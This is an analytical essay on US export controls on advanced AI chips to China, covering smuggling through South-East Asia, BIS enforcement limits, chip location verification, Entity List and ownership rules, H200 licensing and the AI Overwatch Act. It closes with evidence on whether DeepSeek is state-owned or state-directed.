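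In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Eight-chip servers were selling there for around half a million dollars, so $1 billion would have bought about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At that rate, the total would be 64,000 chips a year. The $1 billion is a minimum based on transactions that reporters could trace, so it is compatible with Grunewald and Fist's median but doesn't confirm it.

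Criminal cases give another minimum estimate of the scale of chip smuggling. Evertiq reports that, according to the joint statement, 17 people have been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. As late as May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips.

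### Who does the checking

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for each of 2024 and 2025, and $235 million for 2026. That money has to cover writing rules, processing licences and enforcement for all dual-use goods. The GB300s that Megaspeed reportedly imported in a single month cost more than three times as much.

In 2024 BIS had fewer than 200 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of South-East Asia. It carries out roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to chemicals. American officers have no general right to enter a warehouse in Johor or Singapore, and an owner who agrees to a visit has time to prepare for it. Singapore describes the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed as voluntary.

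Requiring more licences will not necessarily make up for the shortage of inspectors. A licence application helps by giving BIS the buyer's name and planned use before the chips leave, but officials must check the answers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were already stuck at BIS. The administration's departments also disagree about how well it has enforced the controls. According to AFP, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China.

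### Checking a chip's location

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before export, starting 180 days after enactment. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had diverted it to another user or tampered with it. Commerce and the Pentagon would also study further security features. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill released in December 2026 would require companies to track their chips.

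One way to verify location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster. A slow reply proves little, because a legitimate data centre may have a poor connection.

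The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device near the server. It also gives no location for a chip that stays offline, although BIS could treat a long silence as a reason to inspect. Chips already sold would need a software update, which smugglers would refuse to install. Even a perfect system would not reveal remote access, because a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Johor without the chip leaving its authorized location.

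Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building back doors and kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". That is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but checking a chip's location by timing its reply does not require one. Later that year, Nvidia built optional software that can estimate a chip's location. Foster has since said that the company privately told him it could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny.

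Commercial objections to location checks are harder to dismiss. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking features in the H20, and other governments may also dislike having their computers report to an American company. A system that confirmed only which country a chip was in and gave Nvidia no other data would be easier to accept, though Huawei would probably still advertise chips without it.

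### How the countries and companies responded

Four days before the new rule was due for release, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs defended the country's record in a detailed account of the Megaspeed inquiry. In it, the ministry complained about the lack of American help. The day after Megaspeed's listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). He did not announce that Singapore would start enforcing US controls.

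Malaysia had already gone further in law, having required a permit since July 2025 to export or tranship American AI chips, even if they are only passing through. The rule is compatible with Anwar's promise to keep working with Chinese companies, because Malaysia can stop smugglers while welcoming firms that rent computing power within the limits. The American licence requirement makes it harder for Malaysian operators to serve those firms, because operators now need Washington's approval to expand, whoever their customers are.

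Indonesia's problem is different because its most prominent case was an apparently lawful rental, which better customs checks would not have prevented. In Thailand, BIS put Megaspeed's local company on the Entity List, which targets that company more directly than requiring a licence for every Thai buyer would. Brazil has the least to gain from tighter border controls if Washington's real concern there is Chinese-owned data centres.

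Companies moved faster than governments. Before the rule came out, Chinese AI firms were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a Reuters report that cited unnamed sources. Megaspeed's largest landlord dropped it as a tenant. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier to prove, but it would also let operators keep each group of machines below the threshold.

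### Does a country list reward cooperation?

Singapore opened its investigation before it knew that the Americans were interested in Megaspeed, and it has prosecuted other dealers. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. Malaysia introduced its permit and promised in its trade agreement to align with US controls. BIS put both countries on the list despite these steps. A government in Vietnam or the Philippines could reasonably conclude from this that cooperation would not protect it.

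There is still a good argument for listing whole countries rather than individual companies. Smugglers can register a new company in days, but BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List only 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. If every buyer in a listed country needs a licence, officials can examine a new company before it receives any chips. The requirement need not be a punishment if honest buyers get quick approvals. Many of the suspicious shipments went to Singapore and Malaysia, whatever their governments' intentions, and Singapore's refusal to enforce foreign controls gives Washington some reason to act itself.

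The exemption for American companies makes the list look more punitive. The exemption does not depend on anything the host government does, so Malaysia cannot get the same treatment for YTL by improving its customs checks. Malaysian companies are penalized for what a Singaporean company is suspected of doing, while their American competitors gain an advantage. This gives Malaysia's government a reason to complain to Washington but little reason to spend more on inspections.

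BIS could change that by publishing what a country must do to leave the list. Suitable conditions would include sharing customs records on AI servers, allowing inspections at short notice and answering requests for company records within a fixed time. A government should not have to guarantee that no private firm smuggles chips, since a country that looks harder will find more cases. The United States would also need to answer requests from other countries. Singapore's police have been asking for help with an American server maker since July 2025.

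## How US rules decide which Chinese developers to restrict

The licence requirements for Malaysia and its neighbours affect Chinese AI developers indirectly, by limiting the computing power they can rent. US officials also have several legal tests for restricting the developers themselves, and few of these depend on whether a company works for the Chinese state. The headquarters test applies equally to a private start-up in Hangzhou and a state-owned arms maker. The 50 per cent ownership test extends restrictions to companies owned by those already on a US list, whether the listed owners are private or state-owned. BIS adds companies to the Entity List mainly for their conduct. Officials look for state or military ties when they apply the controls on military and intelligence use, compile the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or screen foreign investors in American firms.

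### Where the parent company is based

A seller can usually find out where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters from annual reports and company registers. The place of registration does not count. A test based on registration would miss Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, whose parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands but run from China.

The test is easy to apply and hard to dispute because it ignores state ties, but a company can escape it by moving its headquarters. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A seller applying the test after the move would have found a Singaporean company, although its founders had built the product in China.

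### Who owns the company

Until 2025, a branch of a company on the Entity List faced the same restrictions as the company itself, but a separately incorporated subsidiary did not. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, automatically extended these restrictions to any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed companies together, directly or through other firms. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions rules, partly because exporters already screen for it. BIS has since suspended the affiliates rule.

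The table applies the rule to three invented Chinese AI companies, none of them on the Entity List.

| Owners | Affiliates rule in force | Affiliates rule suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies, with 30 and 25 per cent | Entity List restrictions apply automatically, because the stakes total 55 per cent | No restrictions unless BIS lists the company by name |
| One listed company, with 49 per cent | No automatic restrictions, but the seller must investigate further | No restrictions unless BIS lists the company by name |
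| A state body, with 1 per cent and a board seat | No effect, unless the state body is itself on the list | No effect |

If two listed companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a third company, the stricter owner's terms apply to it, even if that owner has the smaller stake. The restrictions also pass down the ownership chain, so if the third company owns half of a fourth, they apply to the fourth too, even though the listed owners' combined economic interest in it is only 27.5 per cent.

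Under BIS rules, the 49 per cent stake is a red flag. The seller must find out whether the listed owner has other forms of control, such as shared directors, and whether another listed company holds the 1 per cent that would bring listed ownership to 50 per cent. A seller that cannot work out the percentage needs a licence or a licence exception to go ahead. BIS can penalise a seller for an honest mistake, so many would probably refuse the order.

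A fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint a director. The affiliates rule does not count such a stake unless the government shareholder is on a US list. If the shareholder were listed, its board seat would be a red flag.

The rule would make little difference to AI chip sales inside China, since every Chinese buyer already needs a licence for those. It matters more for ordinary computers, software and laboratory equipment, which an unlisted company can often buy without a licence. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 per cent, and it can still list a company by name when a listed owner holds a smaller stake. The threshold still gives a listed company an obvious reason to reduce its stake in another company to 49 per cent.

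When BIS announced the rule, agency head Jeffrey Kessler said it was "closing the loopholes" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed a truce in which China also postponed new controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. In its Federal Register notice, BIS said it would continue to assess the risk from unlisted affiliates, and it scheduled the rule to return automatically in November 2026.

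In November 2026 BIS moved that date to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the truce. BIS gave no reason in its notice, but said it had not yet taken account of the public comments it requested in 2025. If BIS does nothing more, the restrictions return when the extension ends.

The suspension is hard to reconcile with BIS's claim that national security required the rule, since nothing about listed companies' subsidiaries had changed in six weeks. A defender of the truce could answer that American weapons makers need rare earths, so suspending the rule also protected national security. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records a broader complaint from former officials, who say that past administrations refused to bargain with Beijing over export controls.

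### What the company has done

To put an organisation on the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments decides, sometimes with the Treasury. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal indefinitely.

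In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM language models, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. BIS said they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not publish its evidence, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from private investors and local-government funds, but BIS did not give its ownership as a reason. In explaining the listing, BIS also did not say whether Zhipu had sold anything to the armed forces.

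Other AI developers are on the list for different reasons. BIS added SenseTime and Megvii, which make facial-recognition systems, in October 2019 for their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. That ground involves work for the state's police rather than its army. A company could avoid both grounds and still be listed, for example for helping a listed firm obtain American goods.

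Unlike the headquarters test, the Entity List can restrict a private company with proven military customers while leaving a harmless state-owned one alone. But it works only for companies that officials have noticed, and much of the evidence is secret or hard to find in Chinese procurement records. A developer on the list can also keep operating if it finds other chips and investors. Zhipu, for example, continued to release models after it was added to the Entity List, and it sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

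### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of the 2021 defence law. The list covers companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, if the Chinese military owns or controls them or uses them as agents, or if they contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces.

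The law defines contributors broadly, to include companies that receive certain kinds of state help with science and technology and companies in military-civil fusion zones. In September 2025 a federal judge, Paul Friedman, upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. He rejected the Pentagon's argument that the Communist Party indirectly owned the company, but accepted that DJI had received state support as a recognised technology centre and that its drones had substantial military uses. Many large Chinese technology companies could meet that standard.

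Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts with companies on its list, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. Being listed may also make investors and banks wary of a company. But unlike the Entity List, the Pentagon's list does not create an export licence requirement. Tencent has been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025 and can still buy ordinary American goods without a licence, while Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, cannot.

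### Military and intelligence use

BIS's military controls depend on what a buyer does. A "military end use" includes building the item into a weapon, or using it to help develop, operate or repair one. "Military end users" include the armed forces, the national police and any company whose work is meant to support military end uses. The controls can therefore cover a private developer with an army contract but may not cover a state-owned bank with no military work. Separate, stricter rules cover military intelligence agencies.

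The evidence might be a contract, a tender notice, an intelligence report or a patent shared with a military university. BIS names some military end users on a public list, but a seller must also apply for a licence to supply an unlisted one it knows about. A supplier in California will rarely know about a classified contract in China. The test also fits AI poorly. The Chinese army can download a published model without becoming the developer's customer, so the developer's sales records wouldn't show the connection.

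### Control and influence

American investment screening comes closer to detecting a state body that holds 1 per cent of a company and a board seat. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Its rules define control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. That power can come from shares, a special voting right, a contract or board seats. If the American company makes sensitive technology, CFIUS can also review a 1 per cent stake that comes with a board seat, without finding that the investor has control. It reviews both private and government investors, but government-backed investors must give advance notice of some purchases.

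Defence contractors face a similar test, called foreign ownership, control or influence. A company that wants access to classified information must tell the Pentagon about any foreign debts, any foreign directors, any foreign person who owns 5 per cent or more of its shares, and any single foreign source that provides 5 per cent or more of its income. The Pentagon can then demand safeguards, such as a board of approved American citizens, instead of rejecting the company.

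These tests would catch many of the state ties that the affiliates rule misses, but they would be hard to apply to export controls. They rely on disclosure by companies that want something from the US government and face American penalties for lying. A chip seller has no comparable power to make a Beijing start-up reveal its shareholder agreements. BIS could demand the information in a licence application, but it would still have to check the answers in a country where foreign investigators have little access.

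### The rule on H200s

BIS began screening individual buyers inside China in January 2026, when it moved to case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, as long as the seller meets certain conditions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the policy as more flexible and based on the risk of each transaction.

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

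| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The TPP limit is less than 1 per cent above the MI325X's TPP, so BIS almost certainly set it to include that chip. Nvidia could not design a new chip for China just under the limit, because eligible chips must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

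Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The application would go like this:

1. Nvidia reports the chip's specifications and how many it has shipped to American customers. It has to explain any change to the design.
2. It certifies that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
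3. It shows that the total computing power of the H200s sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States since the chip went on sale.
4. It confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no company on the Entity List is involved.
5. It gives BIS the Shanghai company's procedures for checking its own customers, a description of its physical security and a list of expected remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
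6. BIS and the other reviewing departments decide whether to grant the licence.
7. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm that the chips perform as described.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, and BIS can compare shipment figures with sales records. Under the volume limit, Nvidia could send China up to half as many H200s as it has shipped to American users.

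The factory condition is harder to apply. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on versions of the same 4-nanometre process, so capacity for one could often be used for the other. A strict reading of the condition would block most sales while Blackwell chips are scarce, but a loose one lets Nvidia certify that it would not have used the capacity for American customers anyway, which outsiders can hardly disprove.

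BIS also sought to control what a cloud company does with models trained on its chips. If the Shanghai company rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to give the weights of a model trained on them to a user not named in the application. It also may not let a barred user run such a model remotely. These terms are hard to reconcile with the practice of Chinese developers such as Alibaba, which publish weights for anyone to download. The rule does not explain how the terms would apply to a published model.

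The more lenient policy covers only buyers in China and Macau. BIS would still presume denial if Tencent's Singapore subsidiary applied for the same H200s that Tencent could apply to install in Shanghai. BIS does not explain this difference, which oddly favours data centres that American inspectors find harder to visit.

### The 25 per cent tariff

The policy also covers only chips shipped from the United States, so an H200 sent straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, and Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on such imports the day after BIS issued the rule. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route as the way to collect the money.

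Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 per cent of the chip sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so he used a tariff on imports. Congress may still examine whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed chip sales, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The tariff includes no check on who uses a chip. It gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, which critics dislike. It could also reduce sales by making American chips less competitive with Huawei's, depending on how much of the cost Nvidia passes on.

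### Licences, deliveries and Beijing's limits

The best public evidence of how BIS used the rule is a set of licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 under a rarely used power in the Export Control Reform Act. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved about a quarter of them, in licences covering exports from December 2025 to May 2026.

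The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list, account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, found it "astonishing" that Chinese military companies had received so many. The 31 per cent is a share of approvals, not deliveries. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved its licences, but some of the other buyers were added only after theirs were approved.

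Deliveries were much slower. On 11 May the records still listed the chips as approved but not shipped. In July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

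Beijing caused much of the delay by holding back imports for months before it began approving them case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing required companies to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips there still count as sales to China. Beijing's caution makes sense as industrial policy, because every H200 that Tencent installs takes an order away from a Chinese chipmaker.

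Sales then rose sharply before they stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported in late 2025, that would be about 90,000 chips, a tenth of the number BIS had approved. The tariff would have raised about $600 million if it applied to the full price. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China. She did not say why, or whether it would start again.

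### The AI Overwatch Act

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump announced the H200 policy. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before AI chips are exported to China and other adversaries, and would give lawmakers 30 days to respond. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to the system for arms sales, which requires similar notice before the administration sells major weapons abroad.

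Mast's June 2026 amendment would cover chips at least as capable as the H20 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the existing controls' thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and adds one for memory bandwidth. The amendment would cover any chip with a bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, whatever its TPP. The H20 has almost three times that bandwidth, so the amendment would close the gap in the controls that Nvidia used in 2023. Officials could update the thresholds after two years.

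Senator Jim Banks put a version of the act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the negotiated bill of 8 December also includes it. Negotiators may have changed the details, and Faisal's report a few days earlier described a move to ban all sales of Blackwell chips to China.

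With advance notice, Congress would have learned of Tencent's 150,000 H200 chips before they shipped, rather than from records released months after approval. Stopping the sale would have been harder. To block an arms sale, Congress has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. The same procedure for chips would work mainly by embarrassing officials or persuading them to withdraw a weak application.

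Mast says he wants "no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, opposed him. *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* reports that Sacks reposted a claim that former Obama and Biden staffers were using the bill to undermine Trump's authority. One source thought the campaign against the bill had made it more likely to pass. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* against adding the chip measures to the defence bill, saying they would harm the American AI chip industry.

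### Can anyone trust customer checks in China?

Supporters of the H200 sales think large Chinese buyers have good reasons to follow the terms. Tencent, for example, is well known, runs huge data centres and still needs American technology, so it would risk a great deal by renting chips to the army. Nvidia says its licences took more than six months of review and came with strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, told CNBC that approving one chip in four did not look careless. Jensen Huang has argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", because Chinese companies would buy from local rivals instead.

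Critics distrust the people who carry out the checks. The Shanghai cloud company screens its own customers, and Chinese law can require it to help the security services and keep that help secret. BIS reserves the right to verify a seller's certifications by any method it chooses, but to visit a Chinese data centre its officers need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry, which would have little reason to help them find a military user.

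The released records support some of this distrust. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, which suggests that the ratings gave BIS very little information. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found that both had empty offices and connections to companies under US sanctions. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales involving them, and Mast phrased his criticism conditionally. BIS says that several agencies take part in its decisions and that it gave Congress information on denials as well as approvals.

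Although a rejected application would be evidence that the screening worked, a low risk rating for a company with an empty office is evidence that the seller's own checks failed. Cases like this are the easiest to fix, because BIS can require proof of a real business before it considers an application.

Even if the checks were honest, Tencent's use of H200s for its games and chatbots would reduce its need for Huawei chips, which the Chinese army could then buy. The same could happen with engineers and electricity. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026) argues that even small sales are dangerous. Substitution on a small scale would have little effect, though, and Beijing's import limits kept the scale small for most of 2026. It would matter much more if Chinese companies imported all 879,868 chips that BIS approved. If all were H200s, their total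 TPP would be almost twice that of the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

People who see China's military as the main danger can therefore accept some sales if the checks on customers are good. People who want to slow Chinese AI as a whole would find no customer check sufficient, because even approved uses would help Chinese AI advance. Mast has made both arguments. He wants to keep chips from military users, and he also warned at a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia sold its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

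The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a chance to object on either ground, but it would not give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres. Thirty days' notice would have given congressional staff time to find Maginfra's empty office, as reporters did, but the staff would still have had no way to learn who was using Tencent's servers a year after delivery.

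## Whether state-linked developers should be treated differently from private ones

In the OpenAI submission that proposed new country tiers, Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". The label would make no difference to DeepSeek's supply of American chips. OpenAI puts all of China in Tier III, and BIS requires a licence for any company headquartered there, so a laboratory with no state shareholders would face the same obstacles. The label matters more outside China, where governments are deciding which models their ministries and hospitals may use, and where Washington approves large chip sales to Gulf companies that answer to ruling families.

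"State-linked" can mean that a state owns a developer, controls it, funds it, directs particular decisions or has the legal power to compel its help. OpenAI's two adjectives concern funding and control, but Lehane gives no evidence for either. That passage links to only one outside source, a test by Cisco, the network equipment company, of how readily DeepSeek's model produces harmful instructions.

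### Who owns and funds DeepSeek

When OpenAI made the claim, the public record suggested the opposite. Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now* described the founder, Liang Wenfeng, turning away investors and controlling the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Tencent and Alibaba were among those that had tried to invest. TechRadar's article on OpenAI's letter noted that there was no direct evidence of government control.

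State money arrived a year later. In April 2026 Liang still had an effective stake of 84.3 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*. In May, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that a state chip fund was leading DeepSeek's first outside round. But in the round that closed in June, Liang himself put in 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan, Tencent put in 10 billion, and the state-owned National AI Industry Investment Fund put in about 1 billion.

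金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026) reports that most outside investors got no votes, had to keep their shares for five years and could not expect board seats. The exception was the state fund, which bought its shares directly, can vote them and is free to sell. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which sells ownership data, put the fund's stake at 0.28 per cent in August and Liang's at 81.6 per cent.

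In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* disclosed the details, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays in Chinese. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in June.

It is easy to mistake that 27 per cent for the state's share of the company. State investors put in about 28.5 billion yuan, which buys 4.6 per cent at that valuation. With the June stake, the state owns roughly 5 per cent of DeepSeek. It votes very little of that, because of the way the October investors hold their shares:

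1. The investors put their money into a partnership in Hangzhou, which owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.
2. A general partner manages the partnership, and the investors have no votes.
3. The general partner is a consulting company that owns just 0.0001 per cent of the partnership, as 郭 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports.
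4. Liang owns 99 per cent of the consulting company.

Liang therefore controls shares that China Mobile paid for. According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), DeepSeek vetted its investors, turned down at least one and told those who wanted better terms that there was basically no room for negotiation. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. A government that ran DeepSeek through its shares would hardly have to accept such terms. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) draws much the same conclusion from the June round.

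The evidence on ownership is the best in the dispute because much of it comes from public company registrations. Evidence on the terms of the two funding rounds comes more from press reports. Better documents may follow. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) relays reports that DeepSeek plans to apply for a Shanghai listing at the end of 2026, and a prospectus should disclose any significant subsidies.

Subsidies are harder to judge than ownership. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government's purchase of shares counts as a benefit only if it departs from what private investors would normally do. State investors bought into DeepSeek alongside Tencent and several venture capital firms, so their purchase looks like ordinary investment rather than a subsidy. DeepSeek may also have had tax breaks or cheap computing time from local government, as many Chinese technology companies do. Neither OpenAI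 nor anyone repeating its claim that DeepSeek is subsidized has published a figure for such help.

American export controls may have drawn in some of the state money. According to 智东西, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan while DeepSeek was raising its second round. The higher price is more than five times the price in most countries, and it was one reason DeepSeek doubled its target. At 19 million yuan each, the state's 28.5 billion yuan would buy 1,500 servers. A company paying the normal price would have needed much less capital from the state or other investors.

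### Orders from officials

Evidence of state direction is stronger than evidence of state ownership, but most of it comes from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported that some staff had to surrender their passports and that provincial officials screened investors before letting them meet DeepSeek's managers. Its sources did not make clear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the travel limits.

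By May 2026 the travel restrictions had spread, and people working on advanced AI at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in OODA Loop's *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* found that employers sometimes present the restrictions as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. Neither company answered questions about them, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

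If these accounts are right, officials control where DeepSeek's engineers can go and have had some say over who may invest, though a share register would show neither. This is much less control than choosing what DeepSeek builds, and it does little to distinguish DeepSeek from other developers, since Alibaba's researchers face the same limits. DeepSeek's chatbot also refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but this does little to distinguish it either, since Chinese regulations require every public chatbot to follow the Party's political line.

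### Military work and user data

American officials have made much more serious allegations than OpenAI did. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published in April by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and accused it of sending users' data to China. The committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), added that DeepSeek's tools had helped Chinese military research institutes write code and develop models with possible uses in cyber warfare. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) repeated the phrase "state-subsidized" in passing but gave no figure for the subsidy.

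In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not respond. That October, Reuters published its own review of Chinese tenders, patents and research papers, which found about a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on DeepSeek's model.

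These documents are good evidence that the Chinese army wants DeepSeek's models, but weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the army. A contractor can build the published weights into a vehicle without speaking to the company. To show active support, officials would need evidence of a contract, a payment or engineers on site, which they may have. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee that decides on the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The committee's approval suggests that several departments found the case persuasive, though outsiders can't assess the evidence because they haven't seen it.

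The record on personal data is clearer. DeepSeek's privacy policy lets the company share the data it stores in China with public authorities when the law requires. In April 2025 South Korea's data-protection regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and that it had stopped the transfers. The regulator did not find that any of the data had reached the Chinese government. No one has published evidence for Lehane's further claim that DeepSeek uses such data to train systems for the Party.

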